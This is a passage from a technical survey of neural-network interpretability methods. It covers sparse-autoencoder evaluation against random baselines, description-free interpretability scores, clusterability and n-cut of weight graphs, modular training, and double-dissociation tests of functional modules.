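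Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already found a difference between trained and random networks in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Auto-interpretability scores also separated the trained and random versions of this model well. That fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues found in small models, although nobody has established why the gap narrows with size.

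Chess gives an even clearer contrast. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Instead of asking for descriptions, they listed facts about the board in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 facts of this type. Their coverage score is

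coverage = average over facts g of the best F1 that any latent achieves on g,

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). SAEs trained on the real chess model recovered considerably more meaningful structure than SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

Heap and colleagues attribute the different result to the data, since a rare word is often a meaningful concept by itself, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. A simpler reason why a random network should do badly here is that the records list only moves, not board positions, so a latent tied to one token cannot reliably indicate whether a knight is still on f3. The network has to compute that from the sequence of moves. As with Network Dissection, though, coverage depends on the researchers' list of concepts.

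### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The Pythia study trained an SAE on a randomised network. Paulo and colleagues had done the reverse, using an SAE with its random starting weights on a trained network. The untrained SAE's median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. So training the SAE affects the score a great deal, even when training the network doesn't.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested which parts of an SAE need training. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of features, about 20 on average, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 (the average number of active latents) of 20, which matched the data.

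When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK succeeded, the data evidently contained enough information to find the features, and the others failed because of how they were trained.

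In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all among the most common. The features in these data were active independently of one another, which is probably not true of those in a language model.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while restricting some of their weights. In one baseline, the output directions were random and never changed. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, training could adjust the output directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, and training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

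They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Probing selects the latent that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and tests how accurately it classifies new texts. Editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 were:

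| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen output directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen output directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was how accurately a language model could use a description to tell which of 100 passages activated a latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The main result is that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline did that well on both probing and editing. The probing figure comes from the SAE with frozen output directions and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

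Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because its latents can still move toward features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues reply in effect that 0.6 is not a match, and that a random direction has a negligible chance of starting close enough to a particular feature to reach it exactly. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows only about 0.31 with a perpendicular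 feature, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance remained.

The interpretability result has a more serious limitation. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both baselines with restricted output directions had fully trained encoders. The SAE with frozen encoder directions is the fairer baseline because its encoder was mostly random. Its interpretability scores were lower, with only about 30% of latents above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

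Editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, only slightly below the fully trained SAE's 0.527 on the same model.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each measure.

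### Scores that need no description

A low auto-interpretability score may reflect a bad description instead of a latent that is hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring latents without descriptions. It counts a latent as interpretable if a person can tell which passages activate it, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

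In their intruder test, the reader sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. Marks show the active tokens in the other four, and the intruder has marks on random tokens so that it doesn't stand out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% on the passages that activated a latent most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents correlated with theirs at 0.83 and tended to be lower, so Claude was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

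In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. If a latent only indicated whether one property was present, nobody should be able to pick out the different passage more often than by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones 51% of the time. As in image networks, the examples that activate a unit most strongly don't fully show what it responds to.

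Another method, example embedding scoring, uses less compute because it replaces the reader with a small model that turns passages into vectors. It works much like the Machine Interpretability Score for image networks, but uses passages instead of pictures.

The table gives each method's correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test.

| Method | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
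| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test taken by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

By this standard, scoring without the description was little better than fuzzing. The embedding method also needed special training, without which its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.42. Paulo and Belrose trained it on latents that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which may help explain why its scores correlate with fuzzing scores at 0.87. The human standard is also narrow, because the readers were the researchers themselves.

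These methods measure legibility more directly, but they still have the problem found with random networks, that a feature can score well even if the network has learned nothing. For example, an intruder test would be very easy if "papers" were marked in four passages and random words were marked in the fifth.

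## Splitting the weight graph into clusters

Unlike an auto-interpretability score, clusterability doesn't require a reader, whether a person or a language model. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compute it from a network's weights alone and compare the result with scores for shuffled copies of the same network. A lenient reader therefore can't inflate the score, but a good score might still not reflect how the network divides up its work.

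### From weights to clusters

Filan and colleagues build a graph whose edges join neurons in neighbouring layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. For fully connected networks, the graph also includes the input pixels and the outputs.

For a cluster X, let W(X, rest) be the total weight of the edges that leave it, and let vol(X) be the total edge weight of each neuron in X, added up over those neurons. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into clusters is

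n-cut = sum over clusters X of W(X, rest) ÷ vol(X).

A low n-cut means that the network is clusterable. Each term is at most 1, so the n-cut can't exceed the number of clusters.

Suppose one layer contains neurons A1 and A2 and the next contains B1 and B2. The edges A1–B1 and A2–B2 have weight 4, and A1–B2 and A2–B1 have weight 1. Each neuron's edge weights add up to 5, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 10.

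| Division | Weight leaving each cluster | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1, A2 with B2 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| A1 with B2, A2 with B1 | 8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| A1 with A2, B1 with B2 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it. For the natural division in the first row, that share is 20%.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large graph, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier, approximate version of the problem. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight. For k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates for the neurons, and groups neurons that lie close together. In the example, the first eigenvector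 has the same entry for all four neurons, so it doesn't separate them. The second is 1 for A1 and B1 and −1 for A2 and B2, which gives the natural division.

### Shuffling the weights

The n-cut itself measures what Filan and colleagues call absolute clusterability. It is hard to interpret alone because any unevenness in the weights can lower it. If most weights are close to zero, there will be places to cut the graph that remove little weight, no matter where the large weights are.

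Relative clusterability corrects for this by comparing the network with 50 copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. If the original has a lower n-cut than every copy, the arrangement of its weights is probably the reason, since shuffling changes nothing else.

The weights in the four-neuron example can be arranged in six ways. The best n-cut is 0.4 in the two arrangements where the 4s have no neuron in common, and about 1.10 in the four where they share one. The example has the lowest n-cut possible, but a third of its shuffles would tie with it, which is far too many to conclude that the low n-cut came from training. Two layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them, so a low n-cut is much less likely to arise by chance.

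### Which networks beat their shuffles

The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Filan and colleagues pruned some of them until 90% of the weights were zero. They trained some with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and others with penalties on large weights (L1 penalises their absolute values and L2 their squares). The results for digits, averaged over five networks and using 12 clusters, were:

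| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by about 1.1 and that of their shuffled versions by about 1.0, so most of the improvement comes from having many zeros, wherever they are. Weight sparsity and clusterability are therefore not independent scores, which also matters when measuring the modularity of pruned vision transformers.

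Dropout had a larger effect on the arrangement, tripling the gap between the trained network and its shuffles in pruned networks. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), noted that one might expect the opposite, since dropout tends to spread a neuron's weights over many inputs.

Even the pruned dropout networks were only slightly clusterable in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that, on average, about 70% of a cluster's edge weight connects it to other clusters. The earlier version calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

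The L1 result may be partly an artefact. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near zero from L2 networks in which small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because they thought the score didn't reflect most of the network. Shuffling the weights of a network trained with L1 might produce similar fragments, which would explain why the shuffles scored so well.

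Convolutional networks did worse. None of the 40 small ones that the researchers pruned was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and on average they were less clusterable than their shuffles under every kind of training. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually more clusterable than their shuffles only when the researchers used both dropout and pruning. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that 5 of 10 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were also less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles.

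Each of six published networks trained on ImageNet had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the differences were small. The n-cut of VGG-16 was 7.80, compared with 8.21 for its shuffles, and that of ResNet-50 was 4.125, compared with 4.185. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Filan and colleagues think its low n-cut is probably due to its hand-designed modular architecture.

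The results for pruned, fully connected networks were similar with 4, 7 or 10 clusters. With 2 clusters, none of those networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions, so the finding depends on the number of clusters.

### Where the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they made "halves" datasets by squeezing two digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to identify that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task favors processing the two halves separately and combining the results.

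All ten networks trained on sums of digits clustered better than their shuffled versions, compared with five of the ten trained on matching digits. In the clothing version, the counts were ten and eight. These counts support the hypothesis, but the n-cut results were mixed. With digits, the n-cut was lower for sums than for matching, but with clothing labels it was higher.

Filan and colleagues also tested a related hypothesis, that different parts of a network specialise in different types of input. They trained networks on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If parts of the network had specialised, the mixture should have made it more clusterable than either type of image alone. Instead, the pruned networks had n-cuts of about 8.0 or 8.3, depending on how the labels were assigned, between the 7.4 for lines alone and the 8.9 for digits alone.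 The researchers caution that the line images are very artificial.

Their experiments with random data are harder to reconcile with the idea that clusters are sub-tasks. They trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning none was more clusterable than all its shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, which made them slightly more clusterable than the standard networks trained on real digits.

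So clusterability accompanies learning and doesn't result merely from running the training algorithm. But random labels have no meaningful parts for a network to divide among its neurons, so being more clusterable than its shuffled versions can't show that a network has found such parts.

Clusterability also depends on a network's starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy (98.3% against 98.4%). Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well but differ greatly in clusterability, and some of a network's clusters may be left over from its starting weights.

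### Rescaling a neuron

Computing the n-cut requires no data, activations or biases, so it takes little computation. For the same reason, a connection from a neuron that is never active on real inputs counts as much as one the network uses constantly.

It also means that rescaling a neuron can change the score. ReLU rules out most rotations of a layer but allows rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

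Suppose B1 and B2 in the earlier example are ReLU neurons without biases, each connected to two outputs, C1 and C2, with weight 5. If A1, B1 and C1 form one cluster and the rest form the other, each cluster has a volume of 30, with 12 leaving it, so the n-cut is 0.80. Multiplying the incoming weights of B1 and B2 by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 raises each volume to 102, with 21 leaving, and the n-cut falls to 0.41. The outputs stay the same for every input. The n-cut falls because the rescaling moves most of the weight into the first set of connections, where a smaller share of it crosses between the clusters.

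Filan and colleagues recognised this problem when they trained networks to have a low n-cut. Training could lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons, which they say does not make a network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias always had the same overall size. Their general definition of the n-cut does not include this step.

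Comparing a network with its shuffles accounts for rescaling a whole layer, because the shuffles change too. But if a few neurons have much larger weights than the others, shuffling spreads those weights around, so a difference from the shuffles could partly reflect the neurons' scales. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) adjusts each neuron's incoming weights to the same length before looking for clusters, which cancels any rescaling of them.

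### Ablating the clusters

The next step is to test whether the clusters do anything. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* made a first attempt with a network that classified clothing. The researchers ablated the group of neurons that a cluster had in a single layer. They called the group important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons and if ablating it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than ablating any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some groups met these criteria, but many did not.

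They then ablated important groups in pairs. If ablating a later group matters when the network is otherwise intact but not when an earlier group is already gone, the later group probably gets its useful information from the earlier one. Groups in the same cluster seemed to pass information to each other, as expected from the clustering. The researchers warned that their methods gave almost no understanding of what any cluster does.

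Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to more networks. They also divided each cluster by layer and compared every resulting group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. They tested two properties:

- Importance is the fall in accuracy when the group is ablated.
- Coherence is how consistently the group's neurons relate to one feature or class. One measure is the class range, the difference between the largest and smallest fall in accuracy for any class. Another is the image score, which is how strongly a single image, optimised for the purpose, can activate the whole group.

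They summarised each comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is a group's rank among the random sets, expressed as a fraction. It is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets, and higher if unusually many of them rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of 2x ÷ (x + μ), where x is the group's value and μ the average for its random sets, so 1 means no difference. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

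| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class range, effect | Image score, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not reported |

All five Fisher statistics for importance are above 0.98, so the clustering found more highly important groups than random selection would. But in three of the five networks, the average group mattered less than a random set, so the clustering also picked out many groups of little importance.

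The groups did not specialise in classes. Ablating a group usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than ablating a random set did, even in VGG-16, where the groups were more important than average. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups are instead coherent with respect to input features. The Fisher statistics for the image score, which were above 0.98 for every network, support this more strongly than the averages above.

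They had also expected clusters based on correlated activations to do better than those based on weights, since weights contain no information about which inputs occur. Overall they found no clear difference, although the activation-based clusters had much higher image scores on CIFAR-10 (an effect of about 1.33, compared with 0.87 for the weight-based clusters). The lack of a clear overall difference is some evidence that the weight graph contains information about function.

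Clustering the weight graph might simply group duplicate neurons. Ablating a neuron together with all its duplicates would do more damage than ablating a random set, even if the group had no distinct sub-task. Hod and colleagues counter that activation-based clustering should find duplicates more easily, yet its groups were not reliably more important. They also found important groups in networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates.

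The most direct evidence that clusters perform sub-tasks comes from networks trained to add two half-width digits. Nearly all the first-layer clusters that Hod and colleagues visualised responded mainly to one half of the image, while random sets of neurons were less selective. This division of labour is real but easy to detect from the weights, because neurons that respond to the same half have strong connections to the same pixels.

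Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since the tests do not identify what a group computes. The tests also do not establish double dissociation, the standard that Saha and colleagues use for functional modularity. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) similarly treats a cluster in a transformer as a proposed circuit until ablation confirms it. Xu grouped attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that tend to be active together, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating matched random groups.

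### Training networks to be clusterable

If ordinary networks are only weakly clusterable, researchers can train them to be more so. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, did this with a simpler score:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights).

C is 32 ÷ 34, or 0.94, for the natural division of the original four-neuron example, and about 1/k for k equal clusters chosen at random.

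Ordinary networks scored close to that baseline. A CIFAR-10 network divided into two clusters had a C of 0.6, and the language model Pythia 70M divided into four had a C of 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. This is compatible with the earlier results because a network can consistently score better than shuffled copies of itself and still have most of its weight between clusters.

Golechha and colleagues then rewarded a high C during training. They assigned neighbouring neurons to groups of equal size, so they did not need to find clusters first. Two passes of fine-tuning raised Pythia's C from 0.24 to 0.97. They also trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock face, and it solved the task with every component almost completely split into clusters. Its embeddings closely resembled those of an ordinary network trained on the same task, which suggests that both used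 the same algorithm. If so, clusterability can go from low to nearly perfect without a change in the algorithm.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed the connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. On average, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the clustered network. The researchers treat a smaller circuit as a proxy for easier interpretation. However, with four equal clusters, three-quarters of a layer's possible connections run between clusters, and the training penalty pushes those connections towards zero. The penalty would therefore produce some reduction in circuit size even if the clusters had no distinct functions.

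The evidence on specialisation changed between versions of the work. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that clusters learned disjoint circuits for CIFAR-10 classes. The first 2025 version also described specialised clusters, including one that was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. But that test covered only the clustered network, so it could not establish that clustering caused the specialisation.

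The test on GPT-2 did have a control, a model fine-tuned on the same data without the reward for clusterability. In the control, about 30% of the examples needed more than one cluster, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. For many examples in the clustered model, three of the four clusters could each give the right answer alone, so the lower figure partly reflects redundancy between clusters rather than specialisation.

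The researchers later revised the paper and renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. The revised version reports that, in tests on image networks, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, clusters in the trained models were no more specialised than clusters in ordinary models. The circuits were still smaller, but the other interpretability benefits the researchers had expected did not appear.

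## Modules that appear only after a change of coordinates

The clusters that Filan, Hod, Golechha and their colleagues tested were all groups of neurons. But a network can also separate two functions by giving each its own combination of activations across the same neurons. Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations in networks that seemed to have no modules, and often found them. They searched with an optimiser, so the modules may not have existed before the search.

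### Double dissociation in patients and networks

Saha and colleagues' standard for functional modularity is double dissociation, which comes from studies of brain injury. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. A typical example, from *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that injuries to Broca's area impair people's ability to speak, while injuries to Wernicke's area impair their ability to understand speech.

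One brain injury that impairs one skill but spares another is weak evidence that the two use separate systems, because the injury might affect the harder task first. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with opposite reading problems. KT could read all the regular words and made-up words on a test, but only 47% of the irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not the simplest made-up ones. Difficulty can't explain both patterns, so some psychologists inferred that people have separate systems for recalling whole words and for applying spelling rules.

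The inference can fail if both tasks depend on one shared resource. Suppose light damage leaves one person scoring 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while heavy damage leaves another scoring 20% and 40%. Each person does better on a different task, but different amounts of damage to that shared resource could explain both results.

Artificial networks provide other counterexamples. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to meanings. Damaging one set of connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damaging another mainly impaired performance on concrete words, although both sets served both kinds of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and explains them as the tails of a bell curve, since if researchers try enough lesions, a few will happen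 to hurt one task much more than the other. Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged together with other evidence.

### Three ways to divide a layer

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activation vector h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first two parts are meant for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. Q can belong to one of three families, each of which includes the one before it:

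- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each part is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, so each part is a set of perpendicular directions.
- A bounded invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

A two-neuron layer is enough to show the difference. Let a be the quantity that function A depends on and b the quantity that function B depends on.

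| Activations of the two neurons | Simplest map that separates a and b |
|---|---|
| a and b | None needed |
| a + b and a − b | A rotation by 45 degrees |
| a + b and b | An invertible map that subtracts the second activation from the first |

In the second row, ablating either neuron damages both functions, but ablating either rotated coordinate damages only one. In the third row, no rotation separates the two functions, because the directions that carry a and b are not perpendicular.

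For networks trained on explicit tasks, the optimiser adjusts Q together with two linear readouts, one that has to perform task A from z_A and one that has to perform task B from z_B. To test the result, the researchers run the original network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step they convert its state to the new coordinates, set one part to zero, convert back and let the network continue. The double dissociation index is

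DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop),

where the drops are losses of accuracy. This rules out the shared-resource pattern above. If both people would have scored 100% before their injuries, the smaller intended drop is 30 points and the larger unintended drop is 60, so the index is 0.

### Recurrent networks trained on eleven tasks

A recurrent network uses each state to compute the next. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on eleven tasks from neuroscience. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both kinds got more than 95% of trials right on every task.

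The main comparison was between two tasks that seem to share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied much more on one task than on the other, compared with only 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from this kind of evidence that tanh networks lack modules.

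| How the parts were chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by how selectively they vary | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reassignment of neurons found by the optimiser | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The index is therefore unlikely to go much above 0.8, and the softplus networks come close to that. The tanh networks are less separable than the softplus networks, but still considerably separable.

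Like ReLU, tanh gives a network a privileged basis, but the two functions the network computes don't line up with that basis. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* found that on two other tasks, ReLU and sigmoid networks passed through similar sequences of states, while tanh networks passed through different ones. The activation function may therefore affect how a network solves a task, as well as which coordinates are suitable for analyzing the network.

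In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. An invertible map separated the two functions, but neither neurons nor rotations did for any size of part the researchers tried.

| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
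| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time here, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. But the last row shows that both functions also depend on the rest of the state, so these networks contain two separable parts and a substantial shared remainder.

The researchers also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in its evidence, but ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So a network can carry information along a direction without depending on that direction.

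### Content and style, syntax and semantics

That result matters for the experiments on pretrained image and language models, because those experiments used retrieval instead of ablation. Saha and colleagues trained Q to bring matching examples close together. For images, the content part had to match the same scene in different styles, and the style part had to match different scenes in the same style. The training images combined 800 photographs with 800 styles, and the test images 100 new photographs with 100 new styles.

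For each test image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style part, divided by that share in the content part. The content ratio is defined in the same way, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
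| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Most of the other image networks followed the same pattern. The ResNets were the main exception, and in ResNet-50 even the invertible map gave ratios of only about 1.2.

For language models, the syntax part had to match sentences built on the same grammatical template, and the semantics part had to match paraphrases. The score is the intended part's accuracy minus the other part's, divided by the intended part's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, with only the nearest neighbour counted, permutations scored 0 on both syntax and semantics. Rotations scored 0.85 on syntax and 0.48 on semantics, and invertible maps scored 0.95 and 0.79. In Pythia 410M, permutations alone scored 0.33 and 0.16, so its neurons were partly specialised.

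Shared words could explain some of this. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases often share many words. They report very little overlap between sentences with the same template, but they counted only identical tokens in the same position. They represented each sentence by the average over its tokens, so a shared word can make two sentences' representations more similar wherever it occurs. For example, one template's sentences about whales breathing through blowholes and dolphins navigating through echoes all contain "through", "their" and "when".

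The retrieval results show that a linear map can extract content and style, or syntax and semantics, from different parts of a layer, but not that the model uses those parts for different purposes. Saha and colleagues suggest ablation as the next step, for example checking whether removing the content part impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

### Could the search create the modules?

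A freer map can hardly score worse than a stricter one, because it has more ways to separate the same functions. Training also favoured the freer map in the eleven-task networks, because the search for an invertible map started from the best rotation found, and the researchers saved the version that scored highest on a measure similar to the DDI. So the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 in the tanh networks is weak evidence that their functions are arranged at an angle. The motion and colour networks give better evidence, because rotations failed there and an invertible map raised the index from almost zero through most of its possible range.

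If any change of coordinates were allowed, the result would be meaningless. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for naming the right person in a sentence, and the match held in 100% of the interventions. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. Saha and colleagues use a far more restricted set of maps, which are linear and have bounded stretching, although in a few settings the maps stretched some directions about 10,000 times as much as others.

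Testing on new trials rules out a map that fits noise in the training trials. But it doesn't answer the bell-curve objection, because a lesion that happens to separate two tasks in one network will usually do so again on new trials in the same network. The other controls are more useful here:

- For each motion and colour network, the researchers tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned map. The average DDI was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
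- They trained new maps after shuffling the motion and colour answers, and the average DDI was 0.010.
- In the eleven-task networks, they compared reporting the stronger of two stimuli with two variants of that task, one with a delay and one with distracting stimuli. The highest DDI for any linear map was about 0.05.
- In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought both ratios back to about 1.

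Separate input signals can't be sufficient for tasks to dissociate, because each of the eleven tasks has its own signal telling the network which task to do, and the related tasks still didn't dissociate. If separate signals were sufficient, ablating the direction that carries one signal might impair that task alone, even if the tasks shared all their other computation.

All of these controls keep the trained network, so they don't show whether training produced the separation. In the motion and colour task, the two kinds of evidence enter as separate numbers, so even random input weights would usually send them in different directions. A fully random network has no accuracy to lose, so researchers could instead leave the recurrent weights random, train only the output and repeat the search. If the motion and colour parts still dissociated, much of the modularity would come from the inputs.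 For the language models, researchers could test retrieval directly on random weights. Heap and colleagues' results suggest this is worth doing, since random transformers keep different tokens apart.

The search also covers only functions that the researchers named. It can show that motion and colour are separable, but not that this split is the network's most natural division.

### Networks built with two modules

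An alternative is to build the modules first and test whether they specialise in different functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two recurrent modules of 100 neurons each. Each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In an ideal division of labour, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

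The researchers varied p, the share of possible connections between the modules that exist. Their measure of structural modularity, a relative of clusterability, is

Q = (1 − p) ÷ 2(1 + p).

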